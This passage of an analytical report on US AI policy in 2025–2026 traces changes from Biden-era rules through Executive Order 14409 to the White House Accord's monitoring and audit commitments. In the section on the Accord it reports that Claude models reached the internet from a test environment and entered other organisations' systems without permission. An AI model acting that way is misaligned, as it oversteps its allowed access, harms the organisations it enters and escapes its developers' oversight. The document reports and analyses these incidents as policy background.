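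Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy on 11 February at the AI summit in Paris, the successor to Sunak's. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and his complaint that authoritarian regimes had used AI for surveillance, military purposes and propaganda. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

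Vance challenged the priority of safety at both ends of the spectrum, more openly than any senior official under Biden had. He said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". But he also worried about censorship, ideological bias and how foreign governments would use the technology. He wanted to protect American industry, American workers and free speech.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such policies the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race for AI. He argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that the country will be safer if it gets ahead without safeguards. He disputes the first, saying that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen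 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gives up its safeguards permanently for an advantage of a few months. He warns that in the longer term the competitors would race to deploy systems that none of them could control.

His figures are stronger evidence against a lasting lead than against racing. A general in either country might value even a few months' advantage in cyberattacks, and a gap on public tests may not match the gap in military usefulness. But the argument fits Nathan Sears's finding about rivalry between great powers, and Vance's speech was a very clear case of it.

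The AI Safety Institute survived in a changed form. In March, Wired reported that NIST had told researchers who cooperated with the institute to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their goals and to work on reducing ideological bias. The dropped terms were the usual vocabulary for both halves of the spectrum. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

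The new centre remained the contact point for companies and kept the voluntary tests. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to look for hidden dangers in foreign AI, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The mandate no longer included discrimination. It also dropped the explicit reference to system autonomy, perhaps because officials did not yet consider that risk demonstrable. The remaining risks were close to the two examples of misuse that Harris had given in London.

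On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another year to comply. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, keep humans accountable, let affected people appeal, and stop using systems that failed to comply. OMB dropped the separate duties to reduce discrimination, to notify people after an adverse decision and to offer an opt-out. Someone who lost benefits because of a faulty federal algorithm therefore kept much of the protection that Biden had given them, but might not learn that an algorithm was involved.

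The change was sharper for discrimination. In April, Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Most complaints about biased algorithms rely on that theory because software has no intentions to prove. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already removed its AI guidance from its website. In July, Trump shifted the federal concern with bias to political slant in chatbots' answers. His order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

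One of Harris's four examples fared much better. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which passed with support from both parties. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. If the partner in Harris's example carried out his threat to publish such images of a woman, he would now be breaking federal law. Biden's order had asked only for a report on the subject.

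The administration's July 2025 plan also kept more of the security agenda than Vance's speech had suggested. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists the removal of regulations and a review of FTC actions, but also research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), national security assessments, biosecurity measures and safeguards against deepfakes.

| Policy under Biden | What happened to it |
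|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large models | Ended with the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept under a new name, with a mandate limited largely to security and competitiveness |
| Screening of made-to-order DNA | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum | Trump issued his own memorandum in June 2026 |
| Rules for federal use of AI | Rewritten, with most general safeguards kept and the separate duties on discrimination dropped |
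| Action against discriminatory algorithms | Agencies withdrew guidance and gave disparate-impact cases low priority |
| Work on sexual deepfakes | Congress went further than the order |

### The states took up both halves

While the federal government withdrew, state legislators passed laws that resembled parts of Biden's order. A Colorado law passed in May 2024 addressed present harms. It required the makers and users of AI systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law's start date. From January 2026, Illinois prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

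In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The legislature kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. New York adopted a similar law that December, to take effect in January 2027.

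These limits are far below extinction. Still, California put loss of control into binding law when the federal government imposed no such duty. Developers in California must also publish their plans, whereas reports under the Defense Production Act went to the government confidentially.

In a December 2025 executive order, Trump attacked state regulation of AI and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Federal Register, 2025). He said that 50 different state standards would make compliance especially hard for start-ups. He cited Colorado's law as an example of ideological regulation, saying it might force AI models to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

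He has a point, because adjusting a lending program to reduce differences between groups may make some of its predictions less accurate. But a score for a job applicant is a recommendation, not a statement of fact, and an inaccurate program can also discriminate. A system's false output harmed Robert Williams by leading police to arrest him.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used other means. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. That ban is in the same section of the FTC's founding statute that the agency had used in the Rite Aid case to protect people from a biased system,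 and Trump wanted to use it against a state's attempt to provide such protection.

He promised not to ask Congress to override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. He did not name discrimination or catastrophic risk as exceptions, although he left room for other exceptions. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative proposal that, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July.

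### Executive Order 14409 and the 2023 reporting duty

Trump brought frontier models back into presidential policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He opened it by praising his administration for cutting the constraints Biden had placed on developers, then wrote that advanced AI made the nation stronger but also introduced "new national security considerations". Most of the order is about defence against cyberattacks. Agencies had to secure government networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive AI tools, and form a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws.

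Section 3 covers the same ground as Biden's reporting duty.

| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's Section 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No particular statute |
| Participation | Compulsory for covered companies | Voluntary |
| Which models | Dangerous abilities, with a public threshold based on computing power | Advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold from a classified test |
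| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Director of the NSA |
| Misuse | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Evasion of human control, self-replication | Not mentioned |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and the company's own tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Computing clusters | Owners report them | Not mentioned |
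| Approval before release | Not required | Not required, and the section authorises no such requirement |

Trump's version is weaker than Biden's in most respects, but access to a model lets the government run its own tests. Under Biden's version, officials would have read only what a company wrote about its own tests. If every leading developer takes part, officials may learn more about cyber abilities in 2026 than they would have under the 2023 reporting duty, though they may learn nothing about biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself.

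The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not necessarily just before public release. This gives defenders a head start in repairing the flaws that a new model can find. That is a sensible way to deal with cyberattacks, but it would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control during training.

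The new threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on computing power, so a small model that is good at hacking can now qualify. A company could work out for itself whether it had passed the old threshold of 10^26 operations, but it must ask the government whether it has passed the new one, which is secret. Officials had until 1 August to set up the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Smaller companies were unhappy that the rules stayed private.

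The Congressional Research Service found other gaps. Developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to discover a danger. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse. Collecting sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems would also make those systems attractive targets.

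The same briefing says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, which seems to contradict the voluntary approach. Biden's order gave officials no power to do this. Section 3 of Trump's order doesn't either, but its statement about licensing limits only that section and leaves any other powers untouched. In practice, the Trump administration went further against one dangerous model than Biden's ever had. It acted because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, which is strong evidence that Washington took misuse seriously, but not that officials feared for humanity's survival.

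The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The shift is real, but this contrast slightly overstates it. Biden's order had also cited national defence to justify its demands on developers. Three days after signing his own order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which still required AI systems adopted by the security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

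### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The behaviour of the models themselves came back into the discussion during the summer, after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations, so the incidents were a limited form of loss of control rather than misuse.

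On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" was Trump's new official name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

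The Accord is stricter about procedure than the commitments Biden obtained in July 2023, but it covers a narrower range of subjects. The 2023 signatories did not promise permanent auditors or board committees, but they did make promises about bias, privacy and AI-made content, which none of the Accord's four layers covers. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord.

The Accord created no legal duty, though its text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI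 pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for the first steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
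| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

Wheeler's objection applies to these dates too. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. The arrangement could still be useful, since an outside auditor may find problems that employees have overlooked or played down, and a board that has received a critical report cannot later claim ignorance. But the government has no formal right to the results, a right it had under Biden's reporting duty.

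The White House statement on the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that the models do not enter digital systems unexpectedly. Harris had not mentioned this kind of danger in London. The Trump administration had at first dismissed worries about safety, but it was now asking companies to watch for this danger.

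### Which part of the spectrum came back

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House's AI task force. On 15 October it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should deal with rapid AI development. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

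These are nearly the same as the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which were weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Most of the security half of the spectrum therefore came back in 2026, including an early form of concern about loss of control. It consisted mainly of voluntary commitments and studies, and the suspension of Anthropic's model was the exception.

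Much less of the other half of the agenda returned. Executive Order 14409 may help older people targeted by AI fraud, because Trump told prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, and the laws he cited include those on identity theft and wire fraud. The order also offers help against attacks to institutions such as rural hospitals and community banks. But it contains nothing for people wrongly denied a job by an algorithm, and Trump had spent the previous year trying to stop Colorado from protecting them.

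In 2026 the referent object, the thing to be protected, was the nation. Trump wrote in his June order of threats "to our country" and of protecting "our Nation's vital functions". Zuckerberg similarly said the Accord was meant to give "the American people and our customers" confidence that the technology works as the companies intend, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). His mention of customers, who are individuals, makes this a little wider than national security, but it is the language of product safety.

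Anthropic, one of the signatories, was describing a larger danger to investors. In a leaked prospectus, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported the day after the signing. Securities law encourages companies to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so such a warning is partly a legal precaution.
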